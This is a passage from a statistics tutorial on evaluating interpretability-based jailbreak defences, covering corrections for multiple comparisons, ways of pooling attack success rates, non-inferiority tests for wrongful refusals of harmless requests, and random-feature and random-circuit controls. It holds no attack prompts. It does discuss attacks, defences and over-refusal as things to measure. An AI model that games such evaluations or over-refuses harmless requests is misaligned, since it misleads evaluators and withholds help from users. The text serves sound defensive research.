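| Primary | Under the first attack, D has a lower ASR than all four baselines, and it refuses at most 3 points more harmless requests than any of them | 8 | 0.05 each, all required |
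| Next | D's ASR averaged over the six attacks is lower than that of all four baselines | 4 | 0.05 each, all required |
| Last | D has a lower ASR than a named baseline under one of the other five attacks | 20 | Holm, starting at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 |
| Exploratory | Harmfulness and fluency grades for each attack and baseline | 48 | No firm claims |

The plan contains the original 72 tests and eight new ones, four on harmless requests and four on average ASR. (For the tests on harmless requests, which are one-sided, the equivalent threshold is 0.025.)

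Outside the exploratory results, the chance of making any false claim is at most 5%. If the primary claim is false, the group has at most a 5% chance of making it, by the intersection-union argument, and otherwise stops without claiming anything. If the primary claim is true but the claim about average ASR is false, the same reasoning applies to the second claim. If both are true, false claims can arise only in the last 20 tests, where Holm's procedure keeps the chance of making any at or below 5%.

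The primary threshold is therefore 0.05, which is 72 times higher than 0.0007. All four p-values for ASR under the first attack are below it. If D also passes the four tests on harmless requests, the group can claim that D beats all four baselines under this attack without refusing many more harmless requests. On average ASR, D led B1 by 4 points with a p-value of 0.065 after allowing for clustering, so testing stops there under the plan, and even a p-value of 0.0001 under the third attack would be exploratory.

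A group that is unsure its primary claim will succeed can use a fallback procedure, which might test that claim at a significance level of 0.04 and reserve 0.01 for the next. The group can then test the next claim at 0.01 even if the primary claim fails, but if the primary claim succeeds, its 0.04 is added and the next claim gets the full 0.05.

The order needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results. If the group had put average ASR first, it couldn't have claimed anything. A reader should check that the main attack is one that matters, not just the one on which the new defence does best.

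### Controlling the false discovery rate

An ordered plan works badly when the group has no main claim and wants to find which attacks and baselines deserve a closer look. For this kind of screening, the group can control the false discovery rate (FDR) with Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure.

Suppose the group rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value at or below some cut-off *t*. Among *m* tests, it should expect at most *m* × *t* false rejections. If *k* p-values are at or below *t*, the estimated share of false rejections is *m* × *t*/*k*. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure chooses the largest cut-off for which this estimate is no higher than the target, *q*. In practice, the group sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank *k* for which

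p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q,

and rejects the null hypotheses with the *k* smallest p-values.

Here are the nine smallest p-values from the 24 comparisons of ASR, all in D's favour. The other 15 are above 0.10.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0022 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0023 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.0085 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 |
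| 5 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0104 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.0026 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.0028 | 0.0146 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.0029 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.045 | 0.0031 | 0.0188 |

Holm's procedure rejects two null hypotheses and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects five. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.0085, even though that value is above its own threshold, because the next p-value up, 0.009, is below its threshold. With a false discovery rate target of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg would reject eight.

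The difference between Benjamini-Hochberg and Holm grows when many effects are real. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models attribute people's successes and failures to personal qualities or to circumstances. In one set of 600 tests, 478 were significant without correction, 472 under Benjamini-Hochberg and 372 under Holm. With 472 rejections, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 472/600 × 0.05 = 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05, so the correction removed only six results. Raj and colleagues based their claims on Benjamini-Hochberg and used Holm as a stricter check. The advantage of Benjamini-Hochberg can also be small. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo found average power of 26% for Benjamini-Hochberg, 22% for Holm and 21% for Bonferroni.

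An FDR is a poor guarantee for a headline claim, because it applies to the whole list and not to any single comparison. Adding easy comparisons to the list can also make a doubtful one significant. Suppose the group adds 20 comparisons in which D beats an undefended model with p-values below 0.0001. The p-value of 0.030 for B3 under the first attack moves from rank 8 of 24 to rank 28 of 44, where its threshold is 0.032. The difference between D and B3 now counts as significant, although the evidence about B3 hasn't changed. Holm's procedure avoids this problem, because after it rejects the 20 easy hypotheses, 24 remain and their thresholds are the same as before.

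The same property is harmless in a list of leads to follow up, such as SAE features that might respond to jailbreaks. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how AI agents use software interfaces, divides its comparisons this way, applying Holm's procedure to seven primary comparisons and Benjamini-Hochberg to comparisons for individual models.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence, which D's comparisons nearly have. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m preserves the guarantee under any dependence. For 24 tests the sum is 3.78, so a target of 5% becomes 1.3%, and only the smallest p-value in the table passes. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version is not worth using here because Holm's procedure also allows any dependence, gives a stronger guarantee and rejected two null hypotheses.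 It can be worth using in much larger screens with many real effects.

### Average, worst attack or any attack

Combining the six attacks into one ASR reduces 24 comparisons to four, but how the group combines them can determine which defence looks best. In this invented example, three defences are tested against the same three attacks.

| Defence | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Average ASR | Worst attack | Any attack succeeds |
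|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | **20%** |
| F | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | **15%** | 45% |
| G | 5% | 5% | 30% | **13.3%** | 30% | 30% |

E fails on the same requests under every attack, while F fails on different requests under each. When G fails on a request under either of the first two attacks, it also fails on that request under the third. F beats E on average ASR but does much worse than E when a request counts as a failure if any attack succeeds. Each of the three defences is best on one measure.

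The average suits a defence that will face a mixture of attackers who each use one method, provided the weights match the mixture. It also requires the same definition of success for every attack. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, does not pool attack success rates across benchmarks because the benchmarks define success differently.

The worst attack matters if attackers know which method works best and all use it. But the highest observed ASR across several attacks tends to overestimate the highest true ASR. If D's true ASR were 12% under each of six attacks, and the noise in the six results were independent, the highest observed ASR would average about 15% with 200 requests per attack. This bias is almost zero for a defence with one clearly dominant attack, so comparing defences on their highest observed ASR slightly disadvantages one that is equally good against every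 attack.

Counting a request as lost if any of the six attacks succeeds models a persistent attacker who tries them all. This measure gives one yes-or-no outcome per request, so the group can use McNemar's test on 200 rows without adjusting for clustering by request. However, judge errors accumulate across the attacks. If errors are independent, a 2% false positive rate would produce a loss on about 11% of requests even if no attack worked. The share of lost requests also rises with each attack added, so it can only be compared between defences that faced the same attacks.

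The any-attack rate is probably the best primary measure for a defence meant to protect a public system, because real attackers can try more than one method. The group should still publish the ASR for each attack.

### Counting wins

Papers often summarise a large table by reporting how many cells a new defence wins, such as 20 of 24. If the cells were independent and D were no better than its baselines, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.0015. But if the four baselines behave almost identically, the 24 cells amount to only about six independent ones, and winning five of six has a p-value of 0.22.

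The comparisons with the four baselines aren't independent, because D's results appear in all of them. Suppose that all five defences are equally good and that their results are independent and equally noisy. Under one attack, D is as likely as any other defence to come first, so it beats all four baselines 20% of the time. If the four comparisons were independent, it would do so only about 6% of the time. If the ranking carries over to the other attacks because they use the same 200 requests, D's chance of winning all 24 cells could be close to 20%. Treating the cells as independent would put that chance at about 1 in 17 million. Including the harmfulness grades would double the number of cells but add little evidence, since a refusal scores well on both metrics.

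Some researchers count only statistically significant wins. Demšar (2006) argues in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that this makes the result less reliable. If one algorithm beats another on 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly, chance could explain any one win but not all 1,000. Counting only significant wins would give the algorithm a score of zero. For D, averaging the results for each request and then running one test uses all the data and accounts for the dependence between results for the same request.

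### Rank tests across datasets

Demšar recommends rank tests for comparing machine-learning algorithms across many datasets, where scores may not be on a common scale. The sample size for these tests is the number of datasets, regardless of how many examples each contains.

For comparing two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences in score by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks separately for the datasets on which each algorithm did better. In Demšar's example with 14 datasets, the sums were 93 and 12. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level because the smaller sum was no more than 21.

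For more than two, the Friedman test ranks all the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares every pair. Two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

apart, where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of datasets and q is a critical value from a table. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on the same 14 datasets. The largest gap in average rank was 1.18, short of the 1.25 needed to compare all pairs. When he compared the other versions only with the original program, the requirement dropped to 1.16 and the best version passed. Holm's procedure also found the second-best version significantly better. Demšar concludes that a researcher who only wants to know whether a new method beats the existing ones should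 not test every pair, which supports comparing D with its four baselines only.

The six attacks can't be treated as six independent datasets because they use the same requests, and six would be too few anyway. Suppose D has the lowest ASR under every attack and B4 always comes second, so their average ranks are 1 and 2. With five defences and six attacks, the gap between average ranks would have to be at least 2.28 to be significant, even if the group compares only D with the others. A gap of 1 would be significant only with at least 32 attacks.

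Average ranks cause the difficulty because they depend on everything else in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that this can make equal algorithms look different or hide a real difference. In one example, two algorithms each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a direct comparison gives p = 1. Adding three other algorithms moves their average ranks to 2 and 3.5, and the mean-ranks test then finds a significant difference between them. In another example, one algorithm is truly better, and a sign test on the two has 94% power, but the mean-ranks test has less than 5% when three much stronger algorithms are in the table. With real data from 54 datasets, the difference between two classifiers was significant in only seven of the ten possible groups of four.

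Benavoli and colleagues also describe how authors can gain from this by including weaker variants of their own method. Suppose a new defence and a baseline each win on half of the datasets, and the table includes four weaker versions of the new defence. Where the baseline wins, it ranks first and the new defence second. Where the new defence wins, its four variants also beat the baseline, which ranks sixth. The average ranks are 1.5 for the new defence and 3.5 for the baseline, although the two are equally good. Papers on interpretability-based defences often include several steering strengths or partial versions of the method, so this could easily happen by accident.

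Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair of methods, with a correction such as Holm's. Arawjo's simulations support this, since the Friedman and Nemenyi combination had an average power of only 8% on yes-or-no outcomes. Demšar's advice on choosing comparisons and counting datasets is still sound, but the Nemenyi test is a poor choice for comparing defences.

### Combining metrics into one score

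The group can also combine several metrics before testing, as Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*. When all systems answer the same items, they standardise each metric using its mean and standard deviation across all the systems. They then reverse the sign of any metric for which lower is better, average the metrics for each item, and run an ordinary paired test on the result. When the data come from different datasets and can't be paired, they combine the p-values with a harmonic mean. They tried the method on 15 code-completion systems, with three metrics and four programming languages, and found that every pair of systems differed significantly.

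For D, this would work well for ASR and the harmfulness grade, which measure nearly the same thing. It would be misleading for ASR and fluency, because a large gain in one could hide a serious loss in the other. The harmonic mean of two-sided p-values has a similar problem, because it can be small when D is much better on one metric and much worse on another.

The weights also depend on which systems are in the table. If adding an undefended model raises the overall ASR from 16% to 30%, the standard deviation of the outcomes rises from 0.37 to 0.46, and each point of ASR counts for 20% less in the combined score. Ackerman and colleagues let users set their own weights, but the standardisation still depends on which systems are included.

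By default, they correct for multiple comparisons with the Holm-Šídák procedure, which they describe as valid for any dependence between tests. That is true of Holm's original procedure, but the slightly looser Šídák thresholds are valid only if the tests are independent or dependent in certain ways. For four tests the difference is tiny, with a strictest threshold of 0.0127 instead of 0.0125.

### Safety and utility together

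A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the primary claim should require D to be better on ASR and not much worse on usefulness. Usefulness needs a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that D is worse by at least a set margin. Because the claim requires both tests to be significant, each can use the full alpha.

Fluency under attack is a weak measure of usefulness, because a polite refusal is also fluent. Suppose the group therefore runs 400 harmless requests. B1 wrongly refuses 20 of them (5%) and D refuses 24 (6%). D alone refuses eight, and B1 alone refuses four. McNemar's test gives p = 0.39. This non-significant result is not evidence that the defence preserves utility, although many papers would report it that way.

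The confidence interval is more useful. It puts D's extra refusals between −0.7 and 2.7 percentage points, so D passes if the non-inferiority margin is 3 points. If the group had used only 100 harmless requests and found the same rates, with two refused only by D and one only by B1, the p-value would be 1. That looks even more reassuring, but the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.4 points and D would fail. A smaller study makes non-inferiority harder to show, but it also makes a significant loss harder to find, so a defence that only has to avoid a significant loss is more likely to pass when the group collects less data.

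If D and B1 disagree on 3% of harmless requests and D's true refusal rate is 1 percentage point higher, the group needs about 590 harmless requests for 80% power with a 3-point margin. If the true rates are equal, it needs about 260 with the same margin, or about 2,350 with a 1-point margin.

The group has to set the margin before seeing the results and justify it by how many wrongful refusals users would tolerate. *Callability Is Not Operability* specifies a margin of 0.10 in advance for recall, one of its metrics. The losses in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* show how much the margin can matter. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points compared with the original models. With a margin of 2 points, three of the four models would fail on their point estimates alone.

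If each new defence is allowed to refuse 3 points more than the previous one, five generations could add 15 points of refusals even though each one passes its test. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Comparing D with the undefended model as well as with the baselines prevents it.

A Bayesian analysis can express the same idea as a probability. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than 1 percentage point, and reports the probability that the difference is in that range. For D and B1 on 400 harmless requests, with no strong prior assumptions, there is about a 99% probability that D's refusal rate is less than 3 points above B1's, but only about a 49% probability that the two rates are within 1 point of each other. D is probably good enough on this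 measure, but 49% is too low to call the two equivalent.

### Whether to correct at all

Some methodologists reject routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that correction rests on the implausible assumption that chance explains every association in the data. Correction also reduces false positives at the expense of missing more real effects, and Rothman thought scientists should accept some wrong leads when they explore. It also seems odd for the evidence that D beats B1 to weaken because the group tested B4 too.

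Mark Rubin, a psychologist, argues more narrowly in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing* (2021) that a correction is necessary for a claim that at least one of several null hypotheses is false, but not for a claim that requires every test to succeed or a claim about a single hypothesis. If the group tests D against B2 at 0.05 and makes a claim about that comparison only, the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis is 5%, whatever else it tests.

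Rothman objects that correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects easier to miss. This objection is serious, since correcting for 72 tests cuts the group's power to detect an 8-point lead from 75% to 23%. His objection that correction assumes chance explains everything is weaker, because Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate (FWER) whichever null hypotheses are true.

Rubin is right about the error rate of a single test, and the all-or-nothing claim that D beats every baseline already follows this logic. But authors rarely give 72 results equal attention. If the group looks through the table, finds that D beats B3 under the fourth attack, and puts that in the abstract, it is reporting the best of 72 results. It would have made a similar claim if any other test had succeeded, so the relevant error rate is the chance of at least one false positive among the 72 tests,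 even though the abstract mentions only B3.

A correction is therefore needed for claims chosen partly because of the results, but not for a single claim named in advance. A paper that names four baselines in advance and reports all four results falls between these cases. A reader who already uses B2 can reasonably look at the uncorrected p-value for D against B2, but a summary such as "D beats two of four baselines" needs Holm's procedure. Publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values lets readers use whichever fits their question.

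A result can also survive correction without being important. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) reports 20 tests, of which three had p-values below 0.05 and one passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The paper points out that passing this threshold doesn't show how large the effect is.

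## Controls for the interpretability claim

Suppose the tests show that D beats all four baselines under the first attack. A paper on an interpretability-based defence usually also claims that the defence works because it acts on the right features, direction or circuit. Beating B1 to B4 is weak evidence for that, because a jailbreak may depend on exact wording, and almost any disturbance of the model's activations might make it fail. If D works by shifting 20 SAE features, the group has to check that shifting 20 random features doesn't lower the ASR just as much.

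In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a language model, Steerling-8B, that missed medical dangers in patients' messages. The model passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. Switching off the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the catches. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 catches, so the 17 corrections are not evidence that targeting those concepts helped.

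Basu and colleagues report p = 0.84 for the difference between the chosen-concept and random-concept arms. That p-value can't be for the 85 misses alone, because McNemar's test on 26 corrections against 17 gives at most p = 0.22. Either way, the chosen concepts did no better than random ones.

### Building a control

A control should differ from the defence only in the part that the claim is about, so different claims need different controls.

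| Control | What is random | Conclusion if D does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The direction of the steering vector | Any push of that size would do |
| Random features | Which SAE features the defence shifts | The choice of features doesn't matter |
| SAE with random parts | Part of the SAE itself | What the SAE learned there doesn't matter |
| Random edges | Which connections the defence changes | The circuit doesn't matter |
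| Randomised network | The weights of the model under analysis | The analysis may reflect only the wording of the prompts |

Apart from its direction, the control should match the defence in every respect, including the layer, the token positions and the size of the change. For a steering vector, this means scaling a random direction to the same length (norm). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random direction contains hardly any of the defence's direction.

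Drawing every direction with equal probability can make the control too easy to beat, though, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a uniform draw mostly misses the important ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the covariance of real activations from 100,000 tokens, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and rescale them to the same length. The draws then favour directions that the model uses.

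Random SAE features need to match D's in more than number, because most features are inactive on any given prompt and 20 random ones might barely change the activation. The group can draw the random features from those that are active about as often and as strongly as D's, or rescale their total shift to the same norm as D's.

There are two ways to set the control's strength. One is to give every random direction the same norm as D, which shows whether D's direction does more than an equally large change in a random direction. The other is to tune each random direction as the group tuned D, with the same range of strengths and the same limit on refusals of harmless requests. This shows whether a random direction could have made an equally good defence, which is closer to what most papers claim. It also removes the unfair advantage D has under the first method, where every direction uses a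 norm the group chose to suit D.

Random features from a trained SAE still benefit from the SAE's training. Korznikov and colleagues built controls for the SAE itself by training it with one part kept random or nearly random. One version fixes the directions that the features add to the activation at random values, another does the same with the weights that decide when each feature is active, and a third lets the directions move only slightly from a random start. On real language models, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits.

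If D worked equally well with one of these SAEs, its success could not depend on the SAE having learned the model's true features. This would not show that any random SAE works, since training still fits the unrestricted parts of these SAEs to real activations.

### A p-value from a rank

Suppose that the undefended model has an ASR of 58% under the first attack. The group draws 99 random sets of 20 features, tunes each one, and finds that their ASRs average 40%. None is as low as D's 12%. If D's features were just another random set, D would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance of first place would be 1 in 100, so p = 0.01. In general, if *b* of *B* random draws do at least as well as D,

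p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The added ones count D itself. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that many software packages omit them, which makes p-values too small by about 1/*B* and sometimes exactly zero. A p-value of zero would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for any number of tests. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added ones is exact for permutation tests as long as no two draws are equivalent.

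With *B* random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). With 19 draws that is 0.05, and D has to beat every draw to reach it. Reaching 0.0125 takes at least 79 draws, and 0.005 takes at least 199. Extra draws also increase power, because D no longer has to beat every one to reach 0.05. If 2% of random sets were as good as D, D would beat all 19 draws only 68% of the time. With 99 draws, up to four can match D, and it would reach 0.05 about 95% of the time.

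A paper should also report how much the choice of features contributes, which the p-value doesn't show. D lowers the ASR by 46 points compared with the undefended model, and the average random set lowers it by 18, so about 28 of the 46 points depend on choosing these features.

In the group's ordered plan, the test of D against the random control could come right after the primary claim, at the full 0.05 level. If the primary claim is instead that D beats every baseline because of its features, the random control becomes a fifth baseline, and all five tests have to succeed.

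Testing 99 draws on 200 requests takes 19,800 replies per attack, and much more computation if the attack optimises its prompts. The group can't simply reuse prompts optimised against the undefended model, because those may fail against any altered model and make every control look effective. Template attacks avoid this problem because they need no optimisation.

### Random circuits

Researchers were already comparing interpretability results with random baselines by 2018. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal hypothesis tests for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections (edges) between a model's components that supposedly carries out a task. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits, two built into artificial models and four found in trained ones.

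In one test, the null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits at imitating the full model. With 100 random circuits, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, and the published circuit must win at least 96 times to reject the null at the 0.05 level. The test needs at least 29 random circuits, because a circuit that beats 90% of random ones would win 28 out of 28 comparisons about 5.2% of the time, which is just above the 0.05 threshold.

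Shi and colleagues removed each of four published circuits from its model and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. When the random circuits came from the rest of the model, removing the published circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. When they came from the whole model and could share edges with the published circuit, this was true in only three. A paper therefore has to state how it drew its random controls.

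A circuit can pass a test against random circuits and still contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues tested edges one by one, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, and found unnecessary ones in two of the four discovered circuits. In a circuit for predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, they could remove about half the edges without making the circuit less faithful to the model.

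Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied similar controls to a defence. It protects CLIP, a model that matches images to text, against typographic attacks, in which a word written over a picture makes the model misidentify the object. They found circuits that carry the written word and steered the model along their edges. With large lettering, the ASR fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images only from 57.0% to 55.8%. They had set the steering strength to cut the ASR by 90%, so the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result.

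Steering the same number of random edges from the whole model lowered the ASR less, and less consistently. Steering random edges from outside the circuit hardly lowered it until accuracy had dropped badly, and at some settings it made the attack more successful.

A second experiment measured how often the model retrieved a caption with inserted danger words for a harmless image. The undefended rate was 11.68%. Steering along circuits for three kinds of weapon lowered it to about 5%, and steering along random edges, the control, lowered it to about 9%. The random edges therefore produced roughly 40% of the reduction that the circuits did. If the undefended model had been the only baseline, that share would have been attributed to the circuits.

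These averages cover three random seeds. Even if each seed drew new edges, a rank among three draws can't give a p-value below 0.25. The size of the gap is better evidence. For each weapon, it is between two and four standard deviations of the random results.

### When chance is the wrong comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a huge number of tests without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018. The experiment gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. The analysis averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced every layer to its principal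 components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for multiple tests deals with the individually weak correlations, which according to the paper are unlikely to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but it doesn't solve the problem with the probe. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe can still pick up some trace of words like "awful". The association with sentiment is real and would remain significant in a larger sample, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed sentiment.

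The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and rank the real network among them, using the formula above. Its appendix tries this on three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised copies:

- For sentiment, on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a large margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies.
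- For parts of speech, on 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the location of places, the test used another model, Pythia-160M, and randomised everything except the initial representations of the words. Those representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that.

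The sentiment result shows how much of a probe's success can come from the input, though BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar.

For D, this test applies to the analysis but not the defence, because a network with random weights writes gibberish and has no meaningful ASR. The test is still worth running because jailbreak templates contain unusual phrases, so a probe could probably tell them from plain requests even in a random network. If D's features do no better than that probe, they may be responding only to the templates' wording, and a new template could get past them.

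### Screening 65,000 features

If none of the roughly 65,000 features in CC-Delta's smallest SAE were linked to jailbreaks, testing each one at the 0.05 level would still give about 3,250 false positives. These tests are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a table of ASRs.

The 65,000 tests matter for claims about the features, such as "these 300 features respond to jailbreaks". They don't require a stricter threshold for the ASR comparison. If the group tests D on requests that played no part in choosing its features, comparing D with B1 is one test, however many features the group screened.

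Benjamini-Hochberg screening is a natural choice for a list like that. At an FDR of 5%, a list of 300 features requires each p-value to be at most 300/65,000 × 0.05, or about 0.0002. But the procedure tests each feature separately, so features that are active on the same words will usually all pass, even if only one adds any information.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method called knockoffs, which tests whether each feature adds information beyond the others. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but a computer generates it without looking at the labels. The method then works as follows:

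1. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and all their knockoffs.
2. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
3. Choose the smallest threshold *t* for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t)/(the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target FDR.
4. Select the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −*t* therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W above *t*.

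Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE for a small model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. With a target FDR of 10%, it selected 129 of 512 features. By the formula in step 3, at most 11 features can have scored as far below zero as the selection threshold is above it. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can be relevant without being selected.

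| | Benjamini-Hochberg | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether a feature is related to the label | Whether it adds information beyond the other features |
| Main assumption | Independent or positively dependent tests | A known joint distribution of the features |
| Fewest features it can select, if any | 1 | 10 at an FDR of 10%, 20 at 5% |

The assumption behind knockoffs is hard to meet for SAEs. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, although SAE features are usually zero on most inputs, so the FDR guarantee depends on how good that approximation is. The method also needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar had to cut the SAE's 32,768 features to the 512 most active before starting, which could easily remove a feature that responds only to a rare type of jailbreak. The added 1 in step 3 creates the minimum in the last row, so knockoffs would find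 nothing if only five features mattered.

For D, Benjamini-Hochberg is the more practical way to make a shortlist, but neither method shows that changing a feature will change the model's behaviour. Basu and colleagues also trained an SAE on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, 3,695 of its 16,384 features were significantly associated with dangerous cases. At that FDR, about 185 of these would be false positives. Yet steering with the top 20 features corrected none of the model's 79 misses and lost none of its 65 catches. They trained this SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and a better one might have had more effect.

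### Choosing and testing on the same requests

Suppose the group tries 100 sets of features, all with a true ASR of 16%, and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on its 200 requests. If the results for any two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen set will have an observed ASR of about 11%, but its ASR would go back to 16% on new requests.

Random controls don't reveal selection bias if they skip the selection step. The winning set would get a p-value of 0.05 or less more than 90% of the time against 99 new random sets on the same 200 requests, even though it is no better than they are. The solution is to divide the requests into separate groups for finding the features, tuning the strength and measuring the ASR. If the requests come in clusters, such as rewordings of one task, each cluster has to stay in one group.

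Leave-one-out selection is an alternative when data are scarce. In the Steerling experiment, Basu and colleagues chose the concepts for each case using only the other cases. Their most successful method lacked this protection, because they tested a steering vector on the same cases they used to build it. The vector was the difference between Qwen's average activations on the 65 dangers it caught and on the 79 it missed. At the highest strength, steering corrected 19 of the misses but made Qwen miss 4 dangers it had previously caught.

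The vector was tested on the cases that produced it, an advantage a random direction would not have had. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at full strength, where the vector had a net gain of 15 cases. At half strength, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases and the random direction had a net loss of 6. At a tenth of full strength, the two did about equally well. The vector is probably better than a random direction, but its gain at full strength has no control and may be partly due to the advantage of being tested on its own source cases.

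### Finding the same circuit twice

If the identified features or circuit are the right ones, repeating the analysis on similar data should find them again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for a popular family of circuit-finding methods on three language models and three tasks. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data, found a circuit from each, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits by dividing the number of edges they shared by the number of distinct edges across both. The average overlap was 0.56, which for two sets of 20 features would mean sharing about 14.

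Some of the instability is present even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of individual edges in GPT-2 small on single prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Analysis settings can also change the circuit. The bootstrap may exaggerate the instability, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. With newly generated datasets, the average overlap was 0.79.

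Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For D, two sets of 20 features would have to share about 18 to meet this threshold. Żukowska and colleagues found overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8 between repeated circuits for the same type of object, and the overlap grew as they used more images.

Low overlap weakens the claim that D contains the right features. It doesn't affect the claim that D lowers the ASR, because that claim is only about the particular features in D. The group could build a defence from each of several repeated analyses and compare these defences with the random sets. If they all beat the random sets, the method of finding features works, even though no single set is special.

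More than one circuit may also explain the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one with only B. Forcing each component on separately shows that both affect the output. If the output were a harmful reply, a defence that switched off only A would not stop it, because B would still produce it.

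## Choices made after seeing results

Different circuits or sets of features lead to different defences, so the group could build several versions of D. If it tests them all on its 200 requests and reports only the best, the p-values in its paper will be too small. Correcting for the number of tests in the paper doesn't solve this, because that number leaves out the tests on the other versions.

Suppose the group tries D at five layers and four steering strengths, which makes 20 settings. It reports the best setting, with a Bonferroni correction for that setting's 72 comparisons. But any of the 20 × 72 = 1,440 tests could have led to a claim, and each was run at 0.05/72. The upper bound on the chance of at least one false rejection is therefore 1,440 × 0.05/72 = 1, so the correction no longer guarantees that this chance is at most 0.05.

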